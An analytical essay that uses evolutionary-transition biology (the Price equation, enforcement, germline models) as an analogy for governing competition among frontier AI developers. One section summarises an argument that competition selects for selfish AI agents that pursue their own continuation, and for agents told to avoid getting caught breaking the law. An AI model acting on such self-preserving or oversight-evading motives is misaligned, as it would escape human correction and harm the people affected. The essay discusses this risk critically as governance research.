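# Major evolutionary transitions and the suppression of lower-level selection as a model for AI governance

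## Major evolutionary transitions and the comparison with AI developers

In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. Each time, the parts lost most of their independence but could still compete with one another, sometimes in ways that harm the whole. Biologists have studied for decades how this harmful competition is suppressed.

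Frontier developers, meaning the companies and state bodies that train the most capable AI models, seem to face a similar problem. Any one of them may gain by spending less on safety than its rivals, while a serious accident would harm everyone. Perhaps, then, industry bodies, regulators or treaties could restrain competition among developers as certain biological mechanisms restrain it among genes, cells and insects.

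### Selection among cells and among bodies

Natural selection occurs among units that vary, pass on their variations, and leave different numbers of descendants as a result. Organisms fit this description, and so do the cells inside them. Suppose an ordinary cell divides once a day and a mutant divides twice a day. After ten days, the ordinary cell has 1,024 descendants and the mutant has a little over a million. Selection within the body has favoured the mutant, although the result is a tumour. Selection among the parts of a group, called lower-level selection, can therefore favour traits that harm the group.

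Bodies compete as well. A body whose cells restrain their division tends to leave more offspring than one that dies young of a tumour, and the offspring inherit the genes behind the restraint. So selection among bodies opposes selection among cells, and the net effect depends on the strength of each. The Price equation makes this exact by splitting evolutionary change into a between-group part and a within-group part.

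The body starts with some advantages in suppressing selection among its cells. They descend from one fertilised egg and begin almost identical, which leaves selection little variation to work on, and a tumour normally dies with its host. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, however, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils that pass from animal to animal and have persisted for many generations as independent lineages. The host's eventual death also does not restrain a tumour in the meantime, because selection favours mutant cells that outgrow their neighbours now, even if they will kill the body in five years.

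### The list of transitions and the puzzle

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the field its standard list in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. As *Early evolution without a tree of life* sets it out, the list has eight entries:

1. Replicating molecules came together inside compartments.
2. Independent replicators joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA and protein took over from RNA, which had served both as gene and as enzyme.
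4. Simple cells (prokaryotes) gave rise to complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes).
5. Asexual populations became sexual ones.
6. Single-celled organisms became multicellular.
7. Solitary individuals formed colonies.
8. Primate groups became human societies.

Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, cut the list of transitions to seven, dropping sex as a separate entry and adding the origin of plastids, the compartments where plant cells carry out photosynthesis. He also accepted a remark by the biologist David Queller that the theory amounts to two books in one, about new ways of storing and passing on information and about cooperation. The switch from RNA to DNA mostly concerns information, and only the part about cooperation matters for AI governance.

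Major evolutionary transitions raise the question of why the parts do not harm the whole. For a transition to succeed, Szathmáry writes, the higher level must somehow constrain evolution at the lower one. Genes in one cell share its fate, which limits what any of them can gain by harming it, but Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, argue that this effect is much weaker than people often assume. Their main example is the transposon, a stretch of DNA that copies itself into new places in the genome. Transposons harm their hosts, yet they make up around half of the human genome. Each round of mating carries them into new lineages, so they can spread even while they lower the fitness of every organism that carries them.

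So groups need both shared fate and a suppressor, which is any mechanism or body that reduces what a part can gain by competing at the group's expense. Three suppressors matter most in the comparison with AI. In policing, members or specialists of a group repress the selfish behaviour of other members at some loss to themselves, as when honeybee workers remove eggs that other workers have laid. Fair meiosis forms eggs and sperm so that each of two paired gene copies has an equal chance of being passed on, and neither gains by competing with the other. Germline sequestration sets aside, early in development, the only cells that can give rise to offspring, so a skin or liver cell that multiplies wildly can still kill the body but cannot produce the next generation.

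### How widespread is enforcement?

Ågren and colleagues reviewed cooperation from genomes up to partnerships between species and found that selfish behaviour was suppressed at every level they examined. They call this suppression enforcement, which they define as any action that evolved at least partly because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners. The definition excludes anything that limits selfishness only as a side effect.

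They also define it mathematically. Take an individual that interacts with *n* partners and invests an amount *a* in enforcement. Write *z*ᵢ for the selfishness of partner *i*, and *β*ᵢ for how much that partner's selfishness matters to the individual's own fitness. The selfishness the individual experiences is then

*y*(*a*) = Σ *β*ᵢ(*a*) *z*ᵢ(*a*), summed over all *n* partners.

A trait is selfish if a little more of it raises its bearer's fitness and lowers the fitness of others. Investment in *a* is enforcement if a little more of it lowers *y*. Suppose an individual has four equally important partners, three fully cooperative (*z* = 0) and one fully selfish (*z* = 1), so that *y* is 0.25. The individual can lower *y* in two ways. It can stop dealing with the selfish partner, which changes the weights *β* and brings *y* to zero; the review calls this partner choice. Or it can use partner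 manipulation, punishing or restraining the selfish partner until its selfishness falls to, say, 0.4, which brings *y* down to 0.1.

The examples are more persuasive than the algebra. The P element, a transposon first detected in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 1970s, causes defects in the offspring of certain crosses. American populations of the fly took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence it. Honeybee workers raise queens in special cells under tight control, so a larva has little influence over whether it becomes a queen or a worker. In some stingless bees, the larvae can control which they become, and around a fifth of the females develop into queens, far more than the colony needs. The workers kill the extra queens as soon as they emerge.

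The bobtail squid, which houses glowing bacteria in a light organ, is perhaps the most useful case for governance. Each generation of squid picks up its bacteria from the sea, so host and bacteria share no line of descent. The squid has several mechanisms for admitting the right species and promoting light production once the bacteria are inside, and almost no selfish behaviour remains. Ågren and colleagues conclude that enforcement alone can produce an alliance as cooperative as a single organism.

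Researchers have looked for enforcement in a limited number of systems, and a list of those where it exists does not show how often it failed to evolve. The review partly addresses this problem with comparative data and models. Among bees, ants and wasps, and among figs and their pollinating wasps, species with more effective enforcement show more cooperation. These are correlations, but they are drawn from whole sets of related species and not just a few favourable cases. The review also uses six models, ranging from early replicators to plants and pollinators. In all six, selfishness evolved and damaged the group when there was no enforcement. When the models allowed enforcement, it evolved in every one over a wide range of conditions, although high costs could prevent it or reduce its effect.

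In the model of early replicators, sharing a cell gave the replicators too little common interest to cooperate directly, but enough to benefit on balance from contributing to enforcement, which then produced cooperation. If something like this holds for AI developers, they might support a body that restrains all of them even if they will not restrain themselves voluntarily.

### The dispute over the word

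In *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020) agreed that enforcement is central to cooperation but thought the review had stretched the term too far. They argued that in everyday language enforcement means manipulation by force, which benefits the actor at the receiver's expense. They also considered it essential to separate manipulation that works by harming, such as punishing a bad partner, from manipulation that works by helping, such as rewarding a good one.

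Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) rejected both points in their reply. They argued that the everyday definition is so vague that it would cover predators and parasites. They also noted that their review had listed examples of both harm and help, and that the two can have the same evolutionary effect. For example, a host can make a beneficial gut microbe relatively more common by feeding it or by poisoning its competitors.

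The reply seems right about evolution, at least for cases like the gut. But Engelhardt and Taborsky's distinction should still matter for policy. A subsidy for careful developers and a fine for careless ones might produce the same ranking of profits but differ in who pays and how much coercive power someone must hold. The difference in coercive power is large when the developers are rich or belong to foreign states.

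### Mapping the theory onto developers

| Role in the theory | In a body or a colony | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Gene, cell or worker insect | Frontier developer |
| Whole | Organism or colony | The AI industry, a nation, or humanity |
| Suppressor | Policing, fair meiosis, germline sequestration | Industry bodies, regulators, treaties |
| Defection | Unchecked cell division; egg-laying by workers | Racing: cutting safety work to release a more capable model sooner |

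The comparison is loosest for the whole, which has three candidates whose interests can conflict. For example, a national regulator may stop domestic companies from racing one another but want them to beat foreign ones. All three candidates are also doubtful as units in the biological sense. Under the definition used in the review *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, an individual is stable and physically discrete, and its interdependent parts coordinate to achieve common reproductive goals. An industry has no reproductive goals. Whether human society as a whole qualifies is more contested. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a journal issue in which several papers argue that humans have gone through such a transition or are going through one now. It gives the last word to the palaeobiologist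 Daniel McShea, who offers four reasons to think that this has not happened and will not happen soon.

Suppression can work between separate individuals, as it does between the squid and its bacteria, so the comparison can still apply to AI developers. But enforcement does seem to need a common interest worth protecting. Ågren and colleagues give male animals competing for a mate as a case with little prospect of enforcement, because there is no collective benefit at stake. Much therefore depends on whether developers have such an interest. If an accident at one company would ruin the market for all of them, or kill people everywhere, they share an interest in preventing it. A developer that expects the winner to take everything, and thinks the danger is small, is closer to the competing males.

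Developers are also an imperfect match for the parts. Companies vary and compete, but as Rainey notes in his 2026 paper, they do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. "Selection" among developers therefore has to mean something like one company outgrowing another or copying its methods. Rainey adds that AI might make the match closer. If a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge and decision structures came to reside in portable AI systems, people could copy them into new settings and so create descendant firms that resemble the parent. Market competition could then act on combinations of business and AI in a more literally Darwinian way. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, observe that parts repeatedly become simpler over the course of major transitions, and that simpler units are easier to control, but nobody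 expects frontier developers to become simpler. There are further doubts about treating developers as parts, but these two already mean that the table can only be a guide to where to look.

Defection fits the formal definition of selfishness if cutting safety work raises a developer's own prospects and lowers everyone else's. It is hard to identify in practice. Worker bees can find another worker's egg in the comb, but an outsider may be unable to tell whether a developer released a model quickly because it skipped tests or because its engineering was better. Some competition also benefits people outside the industry through lower prices and better products, and a suppressor that treated every fast release as defection would prevent those gains.

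The analogy is strongest in the suppressor row. Ågren and colleagues report that power asymmetries make enforcement easier, and that enforcement can come either from one powerful party, such as a host controlling its microbes, or from majority rule, as in an insect society. A regulator resembles the host, and an industry body resembles the insect majority. Both ways of lowering *y* also have counterparts. A cloud provider that refuses to rent computing power to a reckless developer is practising partner choice, and a government that fines the developer is practising partner manipulation. Treaties fit less neatly because they bind states, which are themselves candidates for the whole. Another difference is that people design these institutions, whereas biological suppressors had to evolve. This should be an advantage, because designers can anticipate a disaster that selection could respond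 to only afterwards.

### Competition as a source of selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, gave an early and influential statement of this worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise let people choose which systems survive. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He infers that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, in the sense of pursuing their own continuation with little regard for humans.

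His example of side-constraints, the rules a company gives an AI agent along with its task, shows the mechanism most clearly. A responsible company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first one has and more, so it will generally do better, and companies that want to keep up will adopt agents like it, even if no one intends that result. It is not enough for some developers to build well-behaved systems, because others can build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

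Much of this argument rests on a story that Hendrycks presents as fictional and far from certain, and the story is better read as a prediction from theory than as a measurement. The weakest step is arguably the inference from competition to selfishness. Hendrycks grants that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but argues that AI development is not such a situation. The 2019 review makes it harder to treat this as a fixed fact about any system, because cooperation often depends on whether an enforcer is present. Hendrycks's own remedies allow for this, since they include institutions that encourage cooperation as well as designing AI agents' motivations and constraining their actions.

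The more recent literature still assumes that firms compete. Rainey (2026) expects that if markets began to select among combinations of business and AI, firms would choose, train and keep staff according to how well they complied with AI-mediated routines and decisions.

### Two other uses of the same theory

In Hendrycks's paper, the selfish units are AI agents, and companies mainly supply the selection pressure. The paper therefore largely applies evolutionary theory in a different way, treating AI systems themselves as a new evolving population. Rainey and his co-author Michael Hochberg also warn that AI evolving under Darwinian principles could produce unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable developments, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). The two levels, developers and AI systems, interact because a race among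 developers could speed up the evolution of their systems, but they call for different suppressors. For example, a rule that limits what a company may train does not directly restrain a system that has begun to copy itself.

The other application is the idea that humans and AI could merge, which Rainey and Hochberg put forward in *PNAS* in September 2025. They compare this to the origin of the complex cell, in which two independent microbes became one organism. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), people shape AI, AI increasingly shapes human thought and action, and humans could end up as subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. Humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub.

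Selection could act on such a pair only if the pair itself reproduced. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested that this could happen if a child received a device running algorithms copied from the parents' devices, so that the combination passed down the family. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's latest paper only sets out how to recognise a merger and does not predict one.

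Suppression means something very different in the merger scenario, where people are the parts that lose their autonomy. Rainey compares the position they might occupy to that of the mitochondrion, which descends from a free-living bacterium and now supplies the cell with energy, but has lost most of its genome and is controlled by the nucleus. In the comparison with AI developers, companies and state bodies would give up some freedom of action, under limits that people set.

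## Selection at two levels: the formal models

Biologists use the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, to keep accounts when selection acts on groups and on their members at the same time. Take a population of groups, some of whose members carry a trait. Write *p*ₛ for the share of carriers in group *s*, and *W*ₛ for the group's growth factor, so that a group with *W*ₛ = 2 doubles in one round. A bar marks an average over the whole population, and Δ marks the change over one round. In this notation, the version that Michod (2022), in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, uses is

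*W̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*W*ₛ, *p*ₛ) + E(*W*ₛ Δ*p*ₛ).

The covariance is the between-group term, and it is positive when groups with more of the trait grow faster. The last term, the within-group term, averages the change inside each group and gives more weight to groups that grow fast. Dividing the sum by *W̄* gives the change in the trait's overall share.

### Two blocs of developers

Suppose two blocs each have ten AI developers of equal size, measured by something like revenue or computing power. Eight developers are cautious in bloc A and two in bloc B, so the cautious share *p* is 0.8 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 overall. Caution helps everyone in a bloc, perhaps because customers and governments trust an industry that has few accidents, and a cautious developer grows by a factor of 1 + *p* each round, using its own bloc's *p*. A reckless developer benefits from the same trust but saves on safety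 work, so its growth factor is 0.5 higher. After a round, the cautious share is the cautious developers' share of total size.

Now add a suppressor in both blocs. It halves the reckless bonus to 0.25 and costs every developer 0.05.

| | No suppressor | Suppressor in both blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in bloc A (cautious / reckless) | 1.80 / 2.30 | 1.75 / 2.00 |
| Growth in bloc B (cautious / reckless) | 1.20 / 1.70 | 1.15 / 1.40 |
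| Average growth (A / B / overall) | 1.90 / 1.60 / 1.75 | 1.80 / 1.35 / 1.575 |
| Between-bloc term | 0.045 | 0.0675 |
| Within-bloc term | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Cautious share after one round | 48% | 51.7% |

Without the suppressor, each bloc's growth differs from the overall average by 0.15 and its cautious share differs from the average share by 0.3, so the between-bloc term is 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. The cautious share falls from 80% to 75.8% inside bloc A and from 20% to 15% inside bloc B. Multiplying each fall by the bloc's growth gives −0.08 in both cases, so the within-bloc term is −0.08. The two terms add up to −0.035. Dividing by the average growth of 1.75 gives a drop of two percentage points in the overall cautious share, even though the more cautious bloc grew faster.

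The suppressor halves the within-bloc term. It also raises the between-bloc term by half, because the reckless bonus had been boosting growth in bloc B, where most developers were reckless. The flat reduction of 0.05 changes neither term, since it applies to every developer, but it lowers total growth. The 20 developers end the round with a combined size of 31.5 instead of 35, and most of the difference is growth lost by the reckless developers.

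With the same numbers, the cautious share still falls, to about 48.2%, if only bloc A adopts the suppressor. If both blocs keep it, the overall share climbs to about 56% by the fifth round and then declines, because caution keeps losing inside each bloc. Most animal bodies avoid this decline because each new body starts from a single cell, which sorts cooperative and selfish cells into separate groups and so renews the differences between groups. Nothing comparable happens to blocs of companies. A suppressor that only weakens the advantage of recklessness would therefore delay the decline, while one that removed the advantage would hold the shares inside each bloc steady.

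### What the terms do not explain

The Price equation is true of any set of numbers, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. A positive between-group term therefore does not prove that belonging to a group made any difference. Suppose every cautious developer grows by a factor of 1.5 and every reckless one by a factor of 1, whichever bloc it is in. Bloc A then grows by a factor of 1.4 and bloc B by 1.1, and the between-bloc term is again 0.045, even though bloc membership has no effect on any developer's growth.

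Michod calls such collections pseudo-groups. In an example he takes from the biologist George Williams, someone divides a herd of deer into groups at random. Some groups run faster on average than others, although no deer runs faster because of its companions. A partial remedy is to estimate counterfactual fitness, the fitness an individual would have if it left the group. For developers, this would mean estimating how well a company would do if it moved to the other bloc. Growth figures alone are not enough for that estimate, so anyone who credits an industry body with its members' success needs some evidence about comparable companies outside it.

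### Genes that mediate conflict

The two-bloc example assumes that a suppressor already exists. From 1996 on, Michod modelled how one could evolve, often with the biologist Denis Roze. Michod's *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality. I* (1997) dealt with organisms that have no germline. Other papers in the series added conflict mediators, which are heritable traits that reduce harmful competition among a group's parts. In *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001), Michod and Roze explain that mediators do this by changing how a group of cells forms or develops.

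The model works as follows. A group starts as one cell, which divides for *t* rounds. Each cell carries one of two versions of a gene: C cells cooperate and D cells defect. At every division a C cell has a small probability *μ* of mutating to D. The model ignores mutation in the other direction, on the grounds that a complex trait is easier to lose than to regain. D cells skip the cost of cooperating and multiply *b* times as fast. Groups with more cooperators produce more offspring, and Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003), in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality IV*, write the fitness of a group as

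*W* = *k*(1 + *βf*),

where *k* is the number of cells, *f* the share of cooperators and *β* the benefit of cooperation.

Michod and Roze worked through a case in which *μ* is 0.003, *t* is 40, *b* is 1.1 and *β* is 30. A group founded by a single cooperator ends up with about 41% defectors. Mutation alone would have produced only 11%. The rest comes from lower-level selection, because defectors replicate 10% faster than cooperators over the 40 rounds. If the group draws its offspring at random from these cells, about four in ten of the offspring will start out as defectors.

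The model then adds a second gene, with an ancestral version m that does nothing and a new version M that creates a germline. M sets aside a line of cells that divides 35 fewer times than the rest of the body. After five divisions, defectors make up under 2% of the germline. M therefore keeps occurring in the same cells as C, and because C cells are fitter across the whole population, M spreads with them, a process biologists call hitchhiking. In the simulation, the frequency of cooperation rises from nearly zero to over 90%. The heritability of group fitness, meaning how closely the success of offspring groups follows that of their parent groups, rises from about 0.6 to almost 1.

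Michod uses the Price equation to follow the change. Before M appears, the between-group and within-group terms are equal and opposite, because selection among groups only just offsets mutation and selection among cells. While M is spreading, the between-group term is larger. The terms balance again once every group has the germline, but with far more cooperation and less change within each group.

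A germline also has a drawback, because its cells do not help with the body's other work. M spreads if and only if a cooperative founder leaves more cooperative offspring with the germline than without it. The measure of cooperative offspring is the group's fitness multiplied by the share of cooperators among its reproductive cells.

Whether M spreads can depend on which cells one counts as lost to the body. If one counts only the few germ cells that the group makes, the ratio for the case above is about 0.6, and M spreads easily. If one instead counts all the body cells that the set-aside cell would otherwise have produced, setting aside one of the first two cells removes about half the body, the ratio rises to about 1.2, and M fails to spread. Waiting until the fifth division removes only about 3% of the body, and the ratio is back near 0.6. Michod and colleagues likewise found that an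 intermediate time is best under the second way of counting, because setting the cells aside earlier prevents more defection but removes more working capacity.

Policing enters the model differently, through a gene that lowers *b*, the temptation to defect, but also lowers *β*, because cells that monitor their neighbours have less time and energy for the group. (Steven Frank's simpler model of mutual policing lets each member choose how much to contribute.) The condition again depends on how much defection the gene prevents relative to the time and energy it uses. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the model for AI governance. The hitchhiking is less relevant, because legislators can adopt a rule without waiting for it to spread alongside good behaviour.

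The model has been more useful for clarifying ideas than for making predictions. It uses one gene to represent the many changes that a real germline needs, and its mutation rate is one estimated for whole genomes, a substitution that Michod and colleagues admit is "clearly a leap". When they applied the model to the green alga *Volvox carteri*, it favoured a germline descended from one founder cell, but the alga uses 16. They attribute the mismatch to limits on cell size that the model omits, which is plausible, but they added this explanation afterwards.

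Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr raised the more basic objection that the model assumes groups can already leave offspring groups, which is part of what a theory of transitions has to explain. Michod replies that at the start some groups are merely more productive than others, and that true group reproduction arises as M changes how groups develop. Rainey, Pierrick Bourrat and Andrew Black start instead from the environment. In their ecological scaffolding model, cells live in separate patches with limited resources and periodically disperse to new ones. This structure makes patches compete as wholes before the cells have evolved any suppressor. Griesemer and Shavit (2023) report in *Scaffolding individuality* that Bourrat distinguishes such groups from true individuals, whose internal mechanisms make them resilient when the environment changes. Michod answers that scaffolding relies on the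 same assumptions as his own models.

The scaffolding idea seems useful for thinking about AI developers, whether or not it is original. If a government bought only from industries with good safety records, industries would compete as wholes even without internal policing. Any restraint this produced might disappear when the government changed its purchasing rules.

### Does the group take fitness from its members?

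Michod's models gave rise to the idea of fitness decoupling. In *Cooperation and conflict during the unicellular–multicellular and prokaryotic–eukaryotic transitions* (2003), Michod and Nedelcu argue that a group's fitness is at first the average of its members' fitness but diverges from that average as a transition proceeds. Sterile insects and ordinary body cells have no individual fitness, yet the colony or body does well. They describe this as a transfer of fitness from the lower level to the higher one. If that were literally true, it would be discouraging for governance, because a successful industry body would have to make its members less successful.

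An experiment by Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2014) with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* appeared to show such a transfer. In an unshaken glass vial, some mutants of this bacterium produce extra adhesive, stick to one another and to the glass, and form a floating mat. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of multicellularity*, belonging to the mat puts a cell at a disadvantage, but the benefits to the group outweigh it. The mats also produce defectors that stop making the adhesive. In one treatment, the researchers let these defectors serve as a primitive germline that founded the next generation of mats, so the life cycle used defection instead of eliminating it.

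After many generations, the researchers let evolved mats compete with an ancestral strain for one full life cycle. The evolved mats were more likely to persist than the ancestral ones, but they contained fewer cells, and their cells also did worse in tests that covered only part of the life cycle. Group fitness had apparently gone up while cell fitness went down.

Bourrat, a philosopher of biology, had argued in 2015 that such comparisons between levels can mislead when the measurements cover different periods. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) developed this criticism in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* and applied it to the *Pseudomonas* result. Their co-authors include Hammerschmidt and Rainey, who had both worked on the original experiment. The paper points out that the experiment measured mats over a whole generation but cells only while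 a mat was developing. Following the cells for longer was nearly impossible in practice.

Their proof is short. Sort the groups by size, and let *c*ⱼ be the number of groups in size class *j*, each containing *k*ⱼ cells. The total number of cells is then

*n* = Σ *k*ⱼ*c*ⱼ, summed over all size classes.

Groups may grow, shrink, die or produce offspring. If the mix of group sizes eventually stabilizes, the number of groups in every size class grows at the same rate, and so does *n*. Cells and groups therefore have the same long-run growth rate, meaning the same fitness. Similarly, if a country's mix of household sizes stays the same, its population and its number of households grow at the same rate.

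Genuine decoupling would require groups that can grow or shrink without limit. Bourrat and colleagues consider this unrealistic for organisms. It is less clearly unrealistic for industries, because companies have no natural adult size, so that assumption needs checking before the proof is applied to them.

Other ways of counting cell fitness may not agree with group fitness. One is to count cells only within a single group, which is the right method for asking whether a tumour will take over a body. Another is Michod's counterfactual fitness, which is how well cells would do if they could not form groups. Michod now uses counterfactual fitness to define decoupling. Alone, a specialised germ cell would survive poorly and a body cell could not reproduce, but together they form a successful organism. He also accepts that the word "transfer" may wrongly suggest a fixed quantity that moves between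 levels.

Bourrat and colleagues agree that counterfactual fitness can be informative, but deny that it explains the transition. Their example is yeast that evolved to grow in snowflake-shaped clusters. Long cells pack better in the clusters, while round cells do better alone. Clustering yeast evolves longer cells because of how they perform in clusters, and would do so even if long cells were also better alone. This argument seems correct, but counterfactual fitness can still measure how dependent the parts have become. A company that could no longer operate outside a shared safety regime would have low counterfactual fitness, but the regime need not have made it less successful.

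### Breaking the trade-off

Bourrat and colleagues focus on trade-offs between traits instead of decoupling. In their model, cells divide their effort between growing and helping the group survive. A cell living alone does best by investing nothing in group survival, but once cells live in groups, some investment is beneficial, so selection increases it. Group fitness then rises while counterfactual cell fitness, the fitness a cell would have if it lived alone, falls. This is the pattern researchers had called decoupling.

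In the first version of the model, more survival always means less growth. In the second version, most mutations that improve one trait still harm the other (the correlation between their effects is −0.9), but a few improve both. The population first evolves quickly along the trade-off through the common mutations, then more slowly as rare mutations let it escape the trade-off altogether. Bourrat and colleagues propose this escape as a better marker of a transition.

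Cyanobacteria are a clear example. They live by photosynthesis, and many also fix nitrogen, turning it from the air into a usable form, but the oxygen from photosynthesis disables the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. Some single-celled species photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen at night. In the filaments of the multicellular *Anabaena*, some cells specialise in fixing nitrogen and exchange it for carbon products from their neighbours, so the filament can do both at once.

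The *Pseudomonas* evidence is weaker. In most of the evolved lineages, mats persisted better but had fewer cells. Two of the 14 lineages improved persistence without losing cells because a genetic switch moved them quickly between the two stages of the life cycle. Bourrat and colleagues tentatively suggest that a higher mutation rate helped these two acquire the rare mutations. Two lineages are too few to show that major transitions generally follow this path.

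If the account is right, it changes what a good suppressor for AI developers would look like. A rule that slows every developer in exchange for safety moves the industry along the existing trade-off. A shared testing laboratory might do better if it specialised in finding dangerous behaviour and worked faster than each company could alone. Members would then have less reason to leave. Whether such an arrangement exists for the most serious risks is an engineering question and cannot be answered from the biology.

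The criticism of decoupling also applies to assessments of regulation. Someone who compares a developer's growth this quarter with the industry's growth over ten years may conclude that regulation benefits the industry at its members' expense. Because the two figures cover different periods, they could give that impression even if every member gained in the long run.

### Extending the Price equation to firms that use AI

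Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the Price equation to firms whose staff includes both people and AI agents. In this version, *π* is performance, such as the quality of someone's work, and *w* is organisational fitness, meaning how much influence or how many resources a person, system or group gains. The change in average performance becomes the sum of

- a between-group term, which is positive when groups that perform better also expand more;
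- a within-group term for humans and another for AI agents, each positive when the better performers gain more influence;
- two cross terms, one pairing the fitness of humans with the performance of the AI agents they work with, and one pairing the fitness of AI agents with the performance of humans.

In Harré's equation, the groups are teams, divisions or firms, and the parts are the people and systems inside them. The equation therefore describes a lower level than competition among frontier developers, although the method could be applied one level up.

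Unlike the terms of the ordinary Price equation, those in Harré's extension need not add up to the actual change. In a firm with one person and one AI agent, each is the only member of its type, so neither can differ from the average for its type, and every within-firm and cross term is zero. Yet if the AI agent performs better than the person and gains influence while the person loses it, average performance weighted by influence changes. The cross terms are better understood as separate indicators of how people and AI systems are matched. Calculating them still requires knowing who works with which system, because they come to zero if every possible pair is given the same weight.

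Harré's worked example of graduated sanctions is simpler and more directly relevant to developers. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and adds a penalty that grows with a player's record. Let *k* be the player's count of defections and *λ* the severity of the rule. The player's years in jail are then:

| Player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
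|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 0 + *λk* | 2 + *λk* |

Without the penalty, defecting saves a year whatever the other player does, so both defect and serve two years each, when cooperating would have meant one each. The penalty reduces the saving to 1 − *λk*. Once *λk* is greater than 1, cooperating is better in both columns. If *λ* is 0.4, for example, cooperating becomes better when the count reaches three. A rule like this allows leniency for early mistakes, and Harré suggests that old offences could gradually drop off the record. Players who look ahead may also cooperate earlier to avoid building up a record.

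The example applies to AI developers only if there are many rounds. If *k* counts only earlier defections, the first defection goes unpunished, and a developer that expects a single release to decide the race has no reason to fear later penalties. The threshold also depends on what defection is worth, which in the game is always one year. If racing gains a company ten times as much, the penalty must be ten times as large, and if the enforcer detects only half of all violations, the penalty must also double. Graduated sanctions are therefore better suited to repeated, moderate violations, such as late safety reports, than to a single violation that could decide the race.

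Harré defines the fitness of a set of rules as the benefit from the behaviour it produces minus the cost of running it, which covers monitoring, sanctions, coordination and updating the rules. Rules with above-average fitness spread through a population of organisations. Peer enforcement, such as answering each defection with another, needs no central monitor but spreads more slowly, and may be unreliable against a much more powerful player.

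Some of these quantities could be measured. For people, Harré proposes promotions, pay and control over budgets as signs of fitness, and output or customer satisfaction as signs of performance. For AI agents, the equivalent signs of fitness are how often an organisation uses a system and how much computing power it gives the system, and the signs of performance are the system's accuracy and error rate. But Harré lists measuring the cross terms with real organisational data as an open question, and does not estimate any of the covariances in the paper's case studies, which range from trading firms to Maine lobster fisheries.

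An analyst applying the ordinary two-level equation to frontier developers would need each company's growth, its bloc and some measure of its caution. Growth is the easiest to obtain. Spending on safety is a poor measure of caution, because a company can spend heavily and still release a dangerous model. There are also so few frontier developers that one company's unusually good year could change the sign of either term in the equation.

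## Related and unrelated partners: fraternal and egalitarian transitions

Most of the models in the previous section describe cells that descend from one founder. AI developers have no common founder, and neither did the partners in some of the most durable alliances in evolution. Biologists therefore distinguish fraternal transitions, which join relatives, from egalitarian transitions, which join unrelated partners. Sister cells that stayed together and became multicellular bodies made a fraternal transition, and the two microbes that formed the complex cell made an egalitarian one. Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, summarises the distinction, which he first drew in 1997:

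| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | Nucleus and mitochondria in a cell, genes in a chromosome |
| Partners | Alike and interchangeable | Different and not interchangeable |
| Initial advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| Control of conflicts | Kinship | Mutual dependence |
| Do some members leave reproduction to others? | Yes | No |

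A clump of identical cells can gain simply from being large, for example because a predator can no longer swallow it. Unrelated partners are more likely to gain by combining abilities. Some marine flatworms, for instance, have no digestive tract and live on nutrients from bacteria inside their cells.

The last row probably matters most for AI. A worker bee can leave reproduction to the queen because the queen's offspring carry many of the worker's genes. A mitochondrion that stopped reproducing could not pass on its genes through the nucleus, which carries different ones. Unrelated partners therefore all have to keep reproducing, and something other than kinship has to keep them from harming one another.

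Kinship removes conflict completely only under strict conditions, which West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, work out. Suppose a young insect can either help its mother raise *B* more offspring or produce *C* offspring of its own. Write *r*ₕ for its relatedness to its mother's offspring and *r*ₒ for its relatedness to its own. Selection favours helping if

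*r*ₕ*B* − *r*ₒ*C* > 0.

In species where both sexes carry two sets of chromosomes, both values of *r* are 1/2 if the mother mates with one male for life. The helper's genes then spread most when the family raises as many young as possible, whoever the parents are. If she mates equally with two males, *r*ₕ falls to 3/8, and the helper must raise more than four of her offspring to outweigh three of its own. Selection may still favor helping, but family members now differ in when helping benefits their genes.

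Some conflict survives even in highly integrated groups. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, the colony forages and disposes of refuse as a unit, but the queen and workers are in conflict over how much to invest in sons and daughters. Unrelated partners can also have conflicting interests over investment in male and female reproduction. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds but not pollen, so a mitochondrial gene that makes a plant male-sterile can spread if the plant then produces more seeds. This puts the nuclear genes at a disadvantage because they are also passed on through pollen.

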